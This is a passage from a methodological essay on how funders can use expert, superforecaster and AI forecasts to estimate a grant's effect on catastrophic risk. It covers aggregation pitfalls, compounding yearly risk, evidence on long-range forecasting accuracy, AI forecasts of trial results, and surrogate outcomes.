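These products are rough estimates. The product of several medians is generally not the median of the products, so a funder with the individual answers should multiply each participant's numbers before taking the median. The baseline also includes some chance that the policy happens. If the experts put the risk at 5 percent overall and 3.75 percent with the network, and the network has a 15 percent chance of happening, the risk without it must be about 5.2 percent. The network then reduces the risk by 1.47 percentage points instead of 1.25.

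Common causes may also inflate the estimated reductions in risk. Williams and colleagues asked for the risk conditional on each policy being implemented, and nuclear-armed states that agree to share a crisis line may already be on better terms, which would lower the risk even without the line. It would be hard to ask participants to imagine that a lottery decided whether states signed an international agreement, but the question could ask them to assume that relations before the signing were the same with or without the agreement.

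Asking about the policies together can reveal overlap between them. If the network and the reviews worked independently, the experts' two reductions would leave 0.75 × 0.80, or 60 percent, of the original risk. The experts forecast that all six policies together would leave 50 percent, so either the other four add little or several of the six prevent the same wars.

### Risks that depend on other events

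The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports how likely 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. They estimated this as things stood, under 13 assumptions about what large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) could do, and with various safeguards in place.

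The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median risk was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safety rules, and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

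The safeguards thus remove 0.85 percentage points, a little over two thirds of the risk, but only in that scenario. A funder has to multiply by the chance that the scenario comes true and by how much the grant makes the safeguards more likely. If the scenario has a 20 percent chance, and a grant raises the chance of both safeguards by one percentage point, the reduction for 2028 is:

> 20% × 1% × 0.85 points = 0.0017 points, or 17 chances in a million

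Conditional answers also help check whether a forecaster is consistent, because the baseline must equal the average of the risks with and without the condition, weighted by how likely each case is. Someone who gives 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI matches the virologists can give that condition at most a 20 percent chance, because 20 percent of 1.5 percent is already 0.3 percent. The experts' answers were roughly consistent, since most of them did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. A forecaster who kept the same conditional answer would then have had to raise the baseline well above 0.3 percent. Panels therefore need a dated description of what AI can already do, and a chance to revise their forecasts when it changes.

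A study published in June 2026 by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative covered many more risks. According to the trade publication IDM, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk up to 2030, with and without cost-effective countermeasures. Without countermeasures, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, every estimate fell, but five stayed above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

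These results are hard to use for a funding decision. The definition of catastrophe covers more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so two risks with the same probability can have very different consequences. Counting the risks above a threshold hides how far each one fell. A countermeasure that lowers one risk from 11 to 9 percent reduces the count, but one that lowers another from 30 to 12 percent does not. The categories also overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but a single AI-assisted attack could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

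### Order, reasons and revision

One survey question can influence the answers to the next. A forecaster who has just read about a pandemic scenario may rate pandemics as more likely than one who has not. In the nuclear study, participants gave their baselines and considered the paths to war a month before they saw the policies, so the policies could not affect the baselines. A funder comparing areas A and B can ask everyone for the shared baseline, then show half the panel area A first and the other half area B first, and compare the two halves' answers. If the order changes the answers by more than the difference between the areas, the answers can't be used to rank the areas.

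Forecasters' written reasons show whether they understood the question. The median participant in the nuclear study spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words. Busy people will rarely do that much work for a panel. One participant in the 2022 tournament needed about 90 minutes for a single initial forecast on pandemics, and found most of the others' notes hasty and tiring to read. A funder with limited time could ask for two short explanations, one of the baseline and one of how the grant would change it.

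Reasons can't replace numbers, because people interpret verbal descriptions of probability differently. Williams and colleagues recount that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30 percent chance of success but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. They also cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. Even numerical questions can confuse people about what they are forecasting. The institute had to revise its introduction to LEAP after an error involving a question that asked people to predict other people's judgements instead of the event itself.

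Many panels let members revise their answers after seeing one another's. The MIT study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's reasoning, and answer again. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues.

Discussion alone has done little to settle disagreements about existential risk. After the 2022 tournament, the institute brought together people worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The two groups differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither changed its forecast much. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found for testing their disagreement was expected to close the gap by only about one point.

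New evidence seems to help more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters saw one another's forecasts and the results of a randomised trial that measured how much language models help people with laboratory work. Their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 then moved closer together, and most fell slightly. Because forecasters received the results and the forecasts together, it is unclear how much of the change came from learning and how much from conformity. A funder can separate the two by collecting forecasts before any discussion, again after new evidence, and again after people see the group's answers.

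### From yearly risk to risk by 2100

The biological study asked about a single year, while the funder's outcome runs to 2100. The earlier formula for cumulative risk over centuries also works for a constant yearly risk f over T years:

> 1 − (1 − f)^T

At 0.3 percent a year, the risk over 75 years is 20.2 percent. Multiplying 0.3 by 75 gives 22.5 percent, a small error. At 1.5 percent a year, multiplication gives an impossible 112.5 percent, while the formula gives 67.8 percent. To turn a long-range forecast F into a yearly one, the formula runs backwards:

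> f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/T)

Comparing forecasts over different periods without converting them to yearly risks can be very misleading. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, security experts gave a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10 percent by 2100. The first forecast is only two and a half times the second, but the yearly risks are 2.2 and 0.11 percent, which differ by a factor of 20. The events also differ, because a single nuclear attack need not kill a tenth of humanity.

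People can also test their own forecasts this way. The same tournament experts gave 1 percent by 2030 and 3.4 percent by 2050. Both correspond to about 0.11 or 0.12 percent a year, so their three medians are consistent with a constant annual risk. Someone who gave 5 percent by 2030 and 6 percent by 2100 would need to explain why nearly all the risk falls in the first few years.

The formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant and known. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent, the average is 0.505 percent, and compounding that average over a century gives about 40 percent. The correct answer is the average of the two compounded risks, 1 and 63 percent, which is 32 percent. A funder should therefore convert each forecaster's yearly risk to a risk over the century before averaging.

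The most serious mistake in estimating a grant's effect is to treat a temporary effect as permanent. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 percent over a 75-year period, and a grant lowers it by one chance in a million. If the effect lasts for all 75 years, the risk over the whole period falls by about 70 in a million. If it lasts for one year, the risk over the whole period falls by slightly less than one in a million. A question about "the annual risk" therefore has to specify which years the grant affects.

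### Combining the answers

Five forecasters give the risk of extinction by 2100, in percent, without and with a grant:

| Forecaster | Without the grant | With the grant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 4.8 | 3.96 | 0.84 |

The five forecasters' answers support four different estimates of the grant's effect, depending on how a funder combines them. The median forecast is 5 percent both with and without the grant, so a funder who publishes those medians will conclude that the grant does nothing, even though three of the five forecasters think it helps. The median of their individual differences is 0.1 points. The mean difference is 0.84 points, and almost all of it comes from forecaster 5. Geometric means, which people often use when forecasts span several orders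 of magnitude, are 3.59 and 3.17 percent, a difference of about 0.43 points.

The first estimate, the difference between the medians, is the easiest to reject because the median forecaster may be a different person in each case, so it may compare two people instead of two situations. Calculating each forecaster's difference first avoids this, but the funder has to keep each person's answers together. Anyone who has only the published medians can't do this calculation.

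The choice between the median and the mean of the differences is harder. A funder who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance of removing 4 points adds 0.8 points to the expected reduction, whatever the others believe. The median limits the influence of careless or dishonest answers, but also that of a forecaster who has correctly noticed something the others missed. The problem is greater in real panels. Excluding seven participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. A few forecasts at the top of such a range largely determine the mean, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

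Before choosing a formula, the funder should ask forecaster 5 how the grant would remove 4 percentage points of risk. She may know of a project that could do it, or she may have meant 4 percent of the baseline or assumed that a world where the grant is made is safer in other ways. If she corrects her second answer to 9.9 percent, the mean difference falls from 0.84 to 0.06 points, while the median stays at 0.1. The funder should also ask forecasters 2 and 3 whether their zeros mean that the grant has no effect or that they rounded.

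## How accurate long-range and causal forecasts have been

However a funder combines the answers, they are of little use unless people can make such forecasts with some accuracy. Forecasting a grant's effect on extinction by 2100 requires predicting events decades ahead and estimating how much difference an action makes. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. The longest-range forecasts scored so far are mostly state forecasts, while most scored causal forecasts concern social programmes with results within ten years.

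### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts for forecasts that nobody could fully score until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports how accurate they were. In both years, forecasters considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and estimated the probability that each would declare itself a nuclear power and conduct a test explosion to back the claim within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the likelihood of 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Canada or a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine.

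Thirteen people took part in 1988, and the researchers counted four of them as specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, and the researchers counted 11 as specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine as specialists in borders. The others in both years were well-educated generalists.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both surveys, so the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions with a 25-year horizon (12 percent). Nine of the 40 possible border changes happened (23 percent).

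In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later commentary on the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured how well the forecasters distinguished countries that went nuclear from countries that did not. They used the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country in the first group is higher than a randomly chosen forecast about a country in the second, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

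Each point on the curve gives the hit rate and false alarm rate for a decision maker who acts whenever a forecast reaches a certain threshold. At a threshold of 30 percent, someone using the specialists' five-year forecasts would have caught 82 percent of the cases of proliferation and raised a false alarm in 4 percent of the cases without proliferation.

| AUC | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
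| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists were almost as good at ranking countries 25 years ahead as five. But the AUC measures only the order of the forecasts, and dividing every probability by ten would leave it unchanged. The Brier score also depends on the size of the probabilities, and the specialists' score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. A forecaster who somehow knew the true 25-year rate of 12 percent and gave it to every country would have scored 0.105. For borders, the 25-year score was about 0.15, and giving the true rate for every forecast would have scored 0.174.

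Expertise improved forecasts only about nuclear weapons. On average, specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71 to 75 percent chance of going nuclear within 25 years, while generalists gave them 51 to 54 percent. Specialists also thought a bomb less likely in countries that could have built one but didn't, such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. When specialists gave a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists. On borders, specialists did slightly worse than generalists, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

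Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that outsiders may overestimate how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon because the work is so technical, while border disputes require less specialised knowledge. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose argument Tetlock and colleagues endorse, thinks expertise helps most when causes are regular but not obvious to everybody. Proliferation has a short list of requirements, while borders change for too many local reasons to follow a regular pattern. AI safety and pathogen detection may differ in the same way, but there are no long-range results to show which of them has the more regular causes.

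### What the 25-year results rest on

Tetlock and colleagues list their study's weaknesses. The samples were small, the test of expertise was crude, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percent, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they say the results came from easy questions in a calm period of history.

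The nuclear result depends on three countries, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. The result would also have been different if more countries had gone nuclear. Specialists gave Iran a 52 percent chance of going nuclear within 25 years. If it had, their advantage over generalists would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed, the advantage would have shrunk by about a tenth, and everyone's scores would have been much worse. In the later commentary, the same researchers warn that wider proliferation, with each country prompting others, would have eliminated the advantage.

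Luck matters even more for catastrophes. In 1997 the forecasters also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Here are the average answers:

| Nuclear weapon used within | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Even if the risk had been 5 percent a year, there would have been a 28 percent chance of 25 years without nuclear war, so the absence of war cannot show that the specialists' lower probabilities were right.

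The specialists and generalists gave almost the same answer for 100 years, so it would make little difference if a funder trusted the specialists about the rest of the century because of their record. The generalists' answers were less consistent, however. If the yearly risk is constant, the specialists' 11 percent over 25 years becomes about 37 percent over 100, close to their answer of 40. The generalists' 18 percent becomes 55, well above their answer of 42. In the other questions too, people who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance within five years usually raised that number too little for longer periods. Forecasters who make this mistake about extinction will give too low a figure for 2100, even if their figure for 2030 is right.

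Tetlock and colleagues also extended the trends in accuracy beyond 25 years. On their curves, border forecasts become as bad as answering 50 percent every time a little after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists still do better than that after 100. Always answering 50 percent is a low standard for rare events. It scores 0.25, where lower is better, while giving the true rate p every time scores p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small. The curves assume that the world keeps changing much as it did between 1988 and 2022.

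The study is of limited help in choosing between A and B. It is evidence that some people can tell which of several familiar dangers is more likely to occur a generation ahead. But they judged kinds of events that had happened before, in a known list of countries, and did not forecast what a programme to prevent proliferation would achieve.

### Why older forecasts teach little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for further evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy and commissioned a study of old forecasts. He learned little of value, even though people have been publishing forecasts for the year 2000 since at least the 1960s, which should provide plenty of evidence.

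Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15.

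Few forecasters gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they were 50 percent confident in each, but badly overconfident if they were 90 percent confident. There is also seldom a simple method to compare the forecasts with, and anyone can build a good record by predicting the obvious, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

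The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises later checked whether the forecasts were right. Where one method seemed more accurate than another, it is unclear why, because the organisers had rarely assigned forecasters to methods at random.

Muehlhauser found Tetlock's earlier research the most useful, because it avoids most of these problems. It showed expert accuracy falling towards chance at longer range, but by less than he had assumed. A popular reading is that accuracy falls all the way to chance after about five years. Muehlhauser still doubted how much a grantmaker could learn from the research. Tetlock had asked, for example, whether a party would keep its majority or a country would spend a larger share of its budget on defence. Muehlhauser's colleagues forecast different things, and many of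 them have been trained in calibration and know to start from a base rate. Few of Tetlock's forecasters would have had that training or knowledge.

Muehlhauser wrote before the 25-year results came out. Those results avoid some of the problems he complained about, because the questions were precise and the forecasters gave probabilities, but his doubt about relevance still applies.

### The 2022 tournament three years later

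The 2022 tournament on existential risk is a more recent test, on subjects closer to the funder's. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

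Both groups underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

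Superforecasters and experts both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

A funder could use such results to decide how much to trust each group's forecasts for 2100. Suppose the funder starts with equal trust in the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI, which average 1.7 percent. The experts gave all four AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did. The ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' multiply to about 65, so the four results together were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. Reweighting the two extinction forecasts by that factor raises the average to almost 3 percent.

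But all four results occurred because AI improved faster than people expected. If the funder counts them as one surprise, the average probabilities of 24.6 and 9.7 percent give a ratio of only 2.5, and the average rises to 2.3 percent. If the funder uses all 38 questions, the two groups roughly tie and the average stays near 1.7 percent. The answer therefore depends on which short-range questions seem relevant. Being right that AI will improve quickly also doesn't guarantee being right about whether it will kill everyone.

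The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views on long-range risk, so giving accurate people more weight would have barely changed the tournament's estimates of risk by 2100. This does not prove that short-range skill is useless over long periods, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. Accuracy was also measured on only 38 questions, so luck affected the scores and could have hidden a weak link.

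A funder who selects forecasters by their scores on short-range questions may also be selecting people who expect little to change, which is a problem when the subject is catastrophe. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast did better than most individuals and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would likewise have been right about extinction every year so far, because it always gives extinction a probability of zero.

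The next group of questions resolves in 2030, when the institute will be able to compare the accuracy of three-year and eight-year forecasts. The funder's deadline is still about 70 years after that.

### Forecasting the results of trials

All but a few of these are state forecasts; the rest are conditional. Poast argues that forecasters should concentrate on conditional claims, because a good theory predicts different outcomes under different circumstances. His example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to its old instability if the NATO alliance dissolved. NATO grew instead, and the major powers of western and central Europe did not fight one another. Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. It would be safer to call it unresolved, because the condition was never met and a conditional prediction market would have refunded all bets.

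Randomised trials solve this problem because a comparison group shows what happens without the programme. Bernard and Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven trials. The forecasters saw early results and predicted later ones. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than laypeople.

Whether forecasters or academics did best depends on the scoring method. In his Manifund report on an earlier version of the study, Bernard found no significant difference between the two groups in how far their best guesses were from the results. The forecasters did better on a logarithmic score, which accounts for the whole range of effects a person considers possible. If two people guess that a programme will raise incomes by 10 percent and it raises them by 5, their best guesses are equally wrong, but the one who allowed for anything from 0 to 20 percent gets a better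 logarithmic score than the one who was sure of 9 to 11.

All three groups were overconfident, though the experienced forecasters were less so. The simulations described earlier take ranges from experts as inputs, so if those ranges are too narrow, the simulations will make the ranking of A and B look more certain than it is.

People already use this small body of evidence to support conclusions about existential risk. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the author prefers the superforecasters' lower estimates of biological catastrophe to the experts' higher ones, for three reasons, one of which is that superforecasters produced better ranges in Bernard's study. The author admits that the evidence is scant and that development programmes are very different from biological disasters over a century. It is a large extrapolation, because Bernard's forecasters could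 see the results from year two, while someone forecasting extinction has no early result to start from.

*Forecasting Social Science*, by the economists DellaVigna and Vivalt, is much broader, with results for 66 of the 100 projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Forecasts can be too high and still rank effects correctly, as when people predict effects of 0.2 and 0.1 and the true effects are 0.1 and 0.05.

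That kind of optimism doesn't change how a funder ranks A and B if forecasters overestimate both effects by the same factor. If they overestimate one effect threefold and the other twofold, the order can change. Even equal optimism matters when the funder is deciding whether either area is worth 10 million dollars. Social scientists can compare past forecasts with results and shrink new forecasts accordingly, but no one has the results needed to work out the right correction for existential risk.

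DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but that expertise in the field of the study did not help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Some forecasters did well across several studies, so there may be superforecasters for causal questions too. A funder could look for them by asking people to forecast trials whose results are due soon.

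### AI forecasts of trial results

AI models can now make such forecasts in large numbers. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models predicted the size of each effect without internet access. Vivalt used only studies whose results first appeared after a model's training data ended, and compared 1,459 forecasts with the results of 36 papers.

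She measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers:

| Method | Median error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.035 |
| Predicting no effect | – | 0.040 |

Astra's squared error was therefore a little over half the error from always predicting no effect. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. Where Vivalt could subtract this variation, Astra's error was 62 percent lower than the error from predicting no effect.

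The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for five of the six models, they did so in 75 to 83 percent of cases. When a model gave a wider range, its best guess tended to be further from the result. Such ranges could help a funder looking for rare successes. Choosing the top tenth of questions by the upper end of the range instead of the average forecast would have changed 21 to 40 percent of the choices.

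The models may have already seen some of the results. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures, such as talks and abstracts, and prompted the models to report any results they could recall. They reported none for these papers, although they recognised some results from papers she had already excluded. When she removed up to half of the papers, starting with the best predicted, the models' forecasts for the remaining papers were still more accurate than using the average effect as the forecast.

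The sample is also unusual in that Vivalt started with 14,103 questions and dropped most of them because she could not match them to a clear result. Studies with longer plans were easier to predict, and vague proposals may be much harder. She compared the models with simple rules, not with people, so the results do not show that AI is better than human experts at this task.

A trial's effect is also far larger than a grant's effect on extinction risk. In the first example, funding area A lowers the risk by ten in a million. With a baseline of 5 percent, that is about 0.00005 SD, roughly a thousandth of Astra's median error. A model that predicted no effect for either area would look very accurate but could not rank them.

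AI models may do less well on conditional questions outside trials. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of ordinary questions about real events. The evidence of a gap on conditional questions is the second-hand report on Astral Codex Ten mentioned earlier. It describes a test more than a year old, and models have improved since, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

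Vivalt's results do not contradict it. A trial plan describes who gets the programme and what the researchers will measure. Random assignment also removes the common causes that make plain conditional questions misleading. To answer a question such as "If this treaty passes, will there be a war by 2035?", a forecaster has to work out why the treaty might pass and what that implies about the chance of war.

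### Scoring causal forecasts in a game

Because no one can run a trial on the whole world, Lee and colleagues use a simulated one. They replay the game Freeciv from a saved point with one thing changed. Since they make the change themselves, nothing earlier in the game can have caused both the change and the outcome.

In separate tests, the researchers switched a civilisation's government to a republic and added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast before it was told of the change and another after, and the researchers scored both against what happened in the changed game. The average forecast improved for all nine models, with the Brier score falling by 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

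To check whether a model changes its answers merely because a question contains the word "if", Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real change of government it worsened to 0.360, so the model was responding to the content of the condition. But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50 percent every time. A possible explanation is that the new government made the game far harder to predict, and the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction but not nearly far enough. That would be discouraging for a funder, whose decision depends on the size of the effect.

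Scores based on one run of each game also depend heavily on chance. Each run gives a yes or a no, so the difference between two runs can only be −1, 0 or 1, even if the change raised the probability by 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues propose running each version many times and comparing forecasts with how often the event occurs. With a probability near 50 percent and 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, small enough to detect a 5-point effect in most cases. With a baseline of 5 percent, detecting an effect as small as area A's with the same reliability would take about 5 billion runs of each version.

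Some evidence suggests that skill at forecasting the game carries over to the real world, at least for ordinary questions. Across 30 models, those that forecast Freeciv well also tended to do well on ForecastBench, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns, which could be chance, and 0.48 at 210 turns. Lee and colleagues report no such comparison for the questions about changes.

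There are good reasons to expect less accurate forecasts on causal questions. A model can learn from published material what a republic does in Freeciv, but nobody has a rulebook for what another 10 million dollars does for AI safety. Real governments, companies and researchers also change their plans when they learn of a grant, unlike the game's scripted opponents. Success in the game would show that a model can work out the consequences of a change when the mechanism is known, but with research grants the mechanism is the main thing people disagree about.

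The game may be more useful for revealing mistakes, particularly about disasters. Lee and colleagues describe a related analysis in which models estimated a level that a civilisation's treasury would have a 10 percent chance of falling below. For forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, the treasury fell below that level about half the time. The models had greatly underestimated how often things go badly wrong over long periods, and in the real world, observing enough catastrophes to discover this could take centuries.

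## Getting useful forecasts before the outcome is known

People who forecast the risk of extinction by 2100 get no feedback for decades, and even a correct forecast earns them very little. At 4 percent interest, a contract that pays one dollar in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents in 2026, because 5.5 cents in a savings account would grow to a dollar over the 74 years:

> 1 / 1.04^74 = 0.055

Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 2 percent chance of happening by 2100, while the market price implies 1 percent. Her expected profit on each contract is one cent in 2100, which is worth about a twentieth of a cent today. Her expected profit on a thousand contracts is worth about 55 cents today, and by her own estimate she has a 98 percent chance of losing her stake.

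The problem is worse if the operator holds the stakes without paying interest. Someone who pays one cent today for the same contract breaks even only if the event has an 18 percent chance. Overpriced contracts are no easier to correct. If a contract on an impossible event is priced at 10 cents, a seller has to lock up 90 cents now to receive a dollar in 2100, when a savings account would have grown the same 90 cents to more than 16 dollars.

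An operator can compensate traders for tying up their money by paying interest on the stakes, but as Astral Codex Ten puts it, gamblers don't want to wait fifty years for their payoff. Interest also doesn't help with a contract that pays out on extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Two people could instead agree that the more worried one receives a dollar now and repays it with interest in 2100 if humanity survives. A lender who sees a 1 percent risk of extinction should then ask for a repayment of $18.40, and one who sees a 2 percent risk should ask for $18.59. But a change of 0.014 percentage points in the yearly interest rate would make the same difference, so the repayment would mostly reflect the two people's expectations about interest rates.

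A funder who can't wait until 2100 can score forecasters on earlier outcomes, or compare their answers with other people's.

### Predicting a long-term effect from early results

A proxy outcome is an earlier result that stands in for the one that matters. In a talk about his tests of this approach, Bernard gives the example of a surgeon who wants to know whether removing a tumour lengthens life. Researchers measure how the operation changes tumour size, look up how tumour size relates to death rates, and combine the two. A social programme can affect people in many ways at once, so the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang extended the method to many proxies. Their version, the surrogate index, needs an experiment with early results and a second data set that contains both the early results and the long-term outcome. It has three steps:

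1. In the second data set, fit a model, h, that predicts the long-term outcome from the proxies, S, and people's background characteristics, X.
2. Use the model to predict the long-term outcome of each person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treatment group.

> estimated long-term effect = average h(S, X) with treatment − average h(S, X) without it

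Suppose pupils who finish secondary school are 30 percentage points more likely to go to university than similar pupils who don't. If a trial raises the share who finish school by 10 points, the estimated effect on university attendance is 3 points. Researchers can calculate this as soon as the pupils leave school.

The method assumes that the programme works only through the proxies. If the trial's cash payments also help with university fees, the 3-point estimate is too low. The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the proxies and the outcome. Ambitious pupils may be more likely both to finish school and to go to university, and if so, finishing school raises university attendance by less than 30 points. Finally, the method assumes that the proxies predict the outcome equally well in both data sets, which would be false if universities had doubled their places between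 the two.

Bernard tested the method on two Colombian trials that paid students to stay in education. He hid the long-term results of one trial and estimated them with a model fitted to the other. When he used all the early results as proxies, his estimates always fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the actual trial result, often near its centre. But when he used only secondary-school results, such as enrolment and dropping out, he estimated almost no effect for a programme that did have one. Nearly all the accuracy came from knowing who had enrolled in higher education by 2012, and he was predicting enrolment and graduation by 2016. Two of the three programmes also had no long-term effect, which is easy to predict if the early effects are also near zero. Bernard concluded that the method worked over four or five years but did poorly over ten, and that people should be sceptical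 of claims to predict effects 50 or 100 years ahead.

In a later test on nine long-running trials in development economics, the surrogate index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever statistical model the researchers used. They suspected this happened because some proxies were missing and the models understated how strongly the proxies predict the outcome. The bias may be smaller for simple programmes, but the evidence on whether it changes with longer gaps between proxy and outcome was inconclusive.

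The estimates were also more precise than the long-term trial results, with standard errors 52 percent as large on average. An ordinary trial would need 3.7 times as many people to match that precision. If the average bias applied to a particular trial, the surrogate index would have a smaller expected squared error than the long-term result whenever the trial's own standard error was above about 0.06 standard deviations. A funder comparing two development programmes could reasonably accept the bias in exchange for the added precision, and could treat the estimate as cautious.

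For extinction, the second data set doesn't exist. Researchers can measure how a grant changes the time it takes to detect an outbreak, but nobody can compare extinction rates across worlds with different detection times. Someone therefore has to judge how the proxy relates to the outcome.

### Questions whose answers would change the forecast

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to collect those judgements. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The interviewee then named earlier events that would change that probability a lot and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening, and estimated the risk again assuming each event had happened. The result is a conditional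 tree, a simple diagram in which each event makes the next more or less likely. A team that included the interviewers then turned the events into 75 precisely worded questions, with deadlines such as 2030, 2050 and 2070.

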